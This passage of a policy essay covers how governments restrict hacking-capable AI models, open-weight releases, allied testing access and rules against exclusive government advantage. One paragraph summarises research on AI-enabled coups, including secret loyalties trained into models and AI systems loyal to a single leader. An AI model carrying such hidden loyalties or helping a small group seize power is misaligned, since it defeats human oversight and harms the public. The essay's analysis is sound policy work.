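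How soon outsiders catch up also depends on choices in China. In October Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own cyber test, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the changes. Nobody outside Moonshot has checked these results, and the changed model still beat its predecessor. The previous week, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. If these efforts succeed, American limits will stay effective for longer, and both governments will have a larger advantage over everyone else.

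### Resilience and open models

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that governments should focus on making computer systems harder to attack. The Center, a Washington think tank, expects openly available models to match Mythos within a year, so it thinks restrictions can only delay the danger. It argues that in the meantime restrictions let a few companies and agencies control who may use the best tools, and draw money and attention away from repairing software. The Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind.

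This approach is hard to carry out quickly. After the Zero Energy test, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to repair flaws within hours and disconnect old systems that they can't update or monitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he admitted none of the advice was new. Many organisations have ignored it for years, and a hospital can't replace old equipment in the four to seven months before open models catch up. The work would also need funding, and the Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that helps American organisations defend their networks.

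Restricting access and building resilience therefore work better together. A delay of a few months is worth having only if people use it to fix weaknesses, and it gives them time to fix more of them.

Supporters of open-weight models go further and say that wide access is itself a defence. Krikorian thinks openness has consistently favoured defenders because they are more numerous and better coordinated. That is plausible for finding flaws in shared software, but less so for protecting small organisations that never install the repairs. According to AISI, users can also keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs, and rely on it because no provider can change or withdraw it. This permanence makes open weights the strongest protection against a government that switches models off. It also prevents a developer from improving the safeguards, banning a user or recalling a dangerous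 model, so open weights offer the weakest protection against criminals.

Limits on hosted models may also push users towards open ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, and Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised its model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) treat such announcements as the market's response to the order. Z.ai can't have trained its model in a day, so the order can have affected only the timing and the advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. The Chinese share grew from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices probably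 explain much of it. Still, a foreign government that lost access to Fable 5 without warning has a good reason to keep an alternative.

### A law for blocking models

Citing the June order, Rozenshtein argued that Congress must write a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington intends to treat advanced models as security assets that it can switch on and off. Lifting the order would settle only the immediate dispute, he reasoned, and officials could send another letter on equally vague grounds.

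In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, two days before the letter arrived, Amodei proposed what such a law might contain. He compared advanced models to aircraft, which regulators test before anyone may fly them. Qualified outsiders would test models trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those dangers, and the law would have to protect developers from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

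Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The accusation fits Yandle's account of rules that attract both moral and commercial supporters, and Anthropic could afford expensive tests more easily than a new rival could. The June order is still a reason to take the proposal seriously. Within days, Anthropic lost its two best models to a government that did not have to publish a standard or consult an outside tester.

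Amodei also wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. He proposed that anyone facing a lawsuit or regulatory action by the government should have AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. This would limit the state exemption directly, which few proposals do. But it would not help targets of secret surveillance, who don't know there is anything to contest. He also does not say whether an intelligence agency could keep using a model that the government had blocked for everyone else.

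### Allies, and the danger of exclusive access

Woodward and Rogoyski called in August for allied countries to have guaranteed access to advanced models, and Britain's experience soon afterwards supports their case. In September Anthropic left AISI, the British testing body, out of the tests of Mythos 5.1 before its release but gave similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had never before excluded AISI from pre-release tests. Other reports that month said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

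By October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes the minister, Kanishka Narayan, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A formal guarantee would be more reliable than goodwill, but the United States could still break it in a crisis, when allies would need it most. Losing access would also harm people outside Britain, because much of the public evidence about these models' dangers comes from AISI.

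*AI-Enabled Coups*, published in 2025 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, presents the most serious version of the worry about concentrated power. Leaders who try to seize power have always needed many people's help, and soldiers or officials can refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group might no longer need their consent. The paper identifies three things that would make this more likely: AI systems loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties trained into a model, and exclusive access to very capable systems. Davidson and his colleagues wanted several independent groups to have access to the strongest capabilities, so that no one group could use them unchecked.

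Nothing in the earlier cases was comparable. The NSA could read a foreign company's messages under the 40-bit rule, but it still needed thousands of employees and contractors, and in 2013 one of those contractors, Edward Snowden, gave the agency's secrets to newspapers. The coup scenario is speculative, and breaking into a simulated network is a small part of what a coup would require. If AI progress became much faster, however, even a lead of four to seven months could matter. The coup argument is therefore more a warning about limits on future models than a description of the limits in 2026.

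Five rules could make it harder for a safety limit to become a lasting advantage for the government that imposes it.

### Publish the criteria

Developers and the public should know which AI abilities lead to which restrictions. A company that read the conditions of the 1992 encryption agreement could design a program with 40-bit keys and be fairly sure of permission to export it, and outsiders could calculate how weak such keys were. But the government never justified the 40-bit length, and it could change the conditions without public comment. Officials therefore also need to publish their evidence and let people challenge it.

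Publishing every detail of an AI test would let developers train their models to pass it. The government could instead publish the result that triggers a limit, such as taking over a well-defended network without human help, and keep the test network secret. It should not rely on one test, because a threshold based only on Zero Energy would have included the effects of a badly configured router.

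### Review the government's own use

Someone outside the agency that uses a restricted model should check how the agency uses it. Such a review can change decisions. The government's process for deciding whether to withhold software flaws eventually led it to disclose some that it had kept secret for years. But the NSA runs the secretariat for that process, and some flaws never go through it.

The President's Review Group had recommended a stricter policy in 2013. It wanted the government to get unknown flaws repaired as a rule. In rare cases, the government could briefly use a flaw for intelligence, but only after senior officials from all the relevant departments had reviewed the decision. That advice suits AI models well. If the NSA gets a new model up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, a reviewer could check that the agency reports the flaws it finds instead of keeping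 them. The reviewer would need a security clearance, so the public would have to trust the reviewer, but it would not have to rely on the people who benefit from keeping the flaws.

### End the limit when others have the technology

A limit should expire once similar technology is available abroad, unless officials can show that the limit still protects people. The 2020 rule on satellite images works roughly this way, normally capping special conditions on new capabilities at three years. The limit on pictures of Israel shows how such a rule can fail, because the Commerce Department left it unchanged for years after Airbus began selling much sharper images. An expiry date works better than a duty to review, because the limit then ends if officials do nothing.

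The tests would have to be repeated every few months, since three years would be far too long for AI. They would also have to assess each ability separately. By August 2026, Kimi K3 could sometimes attack a weakly defended network, so it made little sense to restrict a model merely because it could do the same. But a limit on writing the hardest browser attacks could still have delayed criminals.

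The rule lets the least careful foreign developer decide when everyone else's limits end, so for some dangers a government may reasonably refuse to follow it. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be harder to manage than cyberattacks because attackers have a strong advantage and the harm could be much greater. If AI systems from two suppliers already offered help with biological weapons, that would be a poor reason to permit a third.

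### Give defenders early access

People who maintain important systems should get access to a restricted AI model no later than the agencies that might use it for attack. A list of approved defenders will usually favour the ones that officials already know. In the 1990s, for example, banks and American-controlled companies could get licences for strong encryption, but a multinational's offices on a Chinese-owned site did not easily qualify.

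Anthropic's first partners were mostly large companies for the same reason. Hospitals and small software projects have more trouble proving that they are trustworthy, and every new user adds another chance of a leak, as the unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on its first day showed. Hospitals and small projects also have fewer people to make repairs, so access should come with help fixing flaws. Otherwise, the projects that had fixed only 97 of 1,596 flaws will just receive longer lists of flaws to fix.

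### Separate the judge from the user

The agency that decides whether a model is too dangerous for the public should not also gain from having sole access to it. The Review Group followed this principle when it advised taking the defensive directorate out of the NSA. The group also said the government should not undermine encryption standards, and it wanted different people to lead the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's force for attacking and defending networks. President Obama kept one person in charge of both.

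The June executive order repeated the arrangement that worried the group by letting the NSA's director decide how capable a model must be before the government can ask to see it early. He might set a low threshold out of caution, or because the agency wants to use as many new models as possible to look for flaws. Outsiders could not tell which reason explained his choice, and he might not be sure himself.

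Moving the decision to a civilian agency would help, but civilian status alone is not enough. NIST was a civilian agency when it issued Dual_EC_DRBG, and it accepted constants from the NSA that it could not check. An agency that judges AI models needs its own experts and computers, and permission to publish its findings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, has some of the experts. But according to Krikorian, the administration told its AI testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the June order.

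Such an agency also needs the power to act on its results. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, praised AISI for publishing its tests within six days of Anthropic's announcement, but noted that Britain's response had no enforcement power. The Commerce Department used its enforcement power in June without publishing a test.
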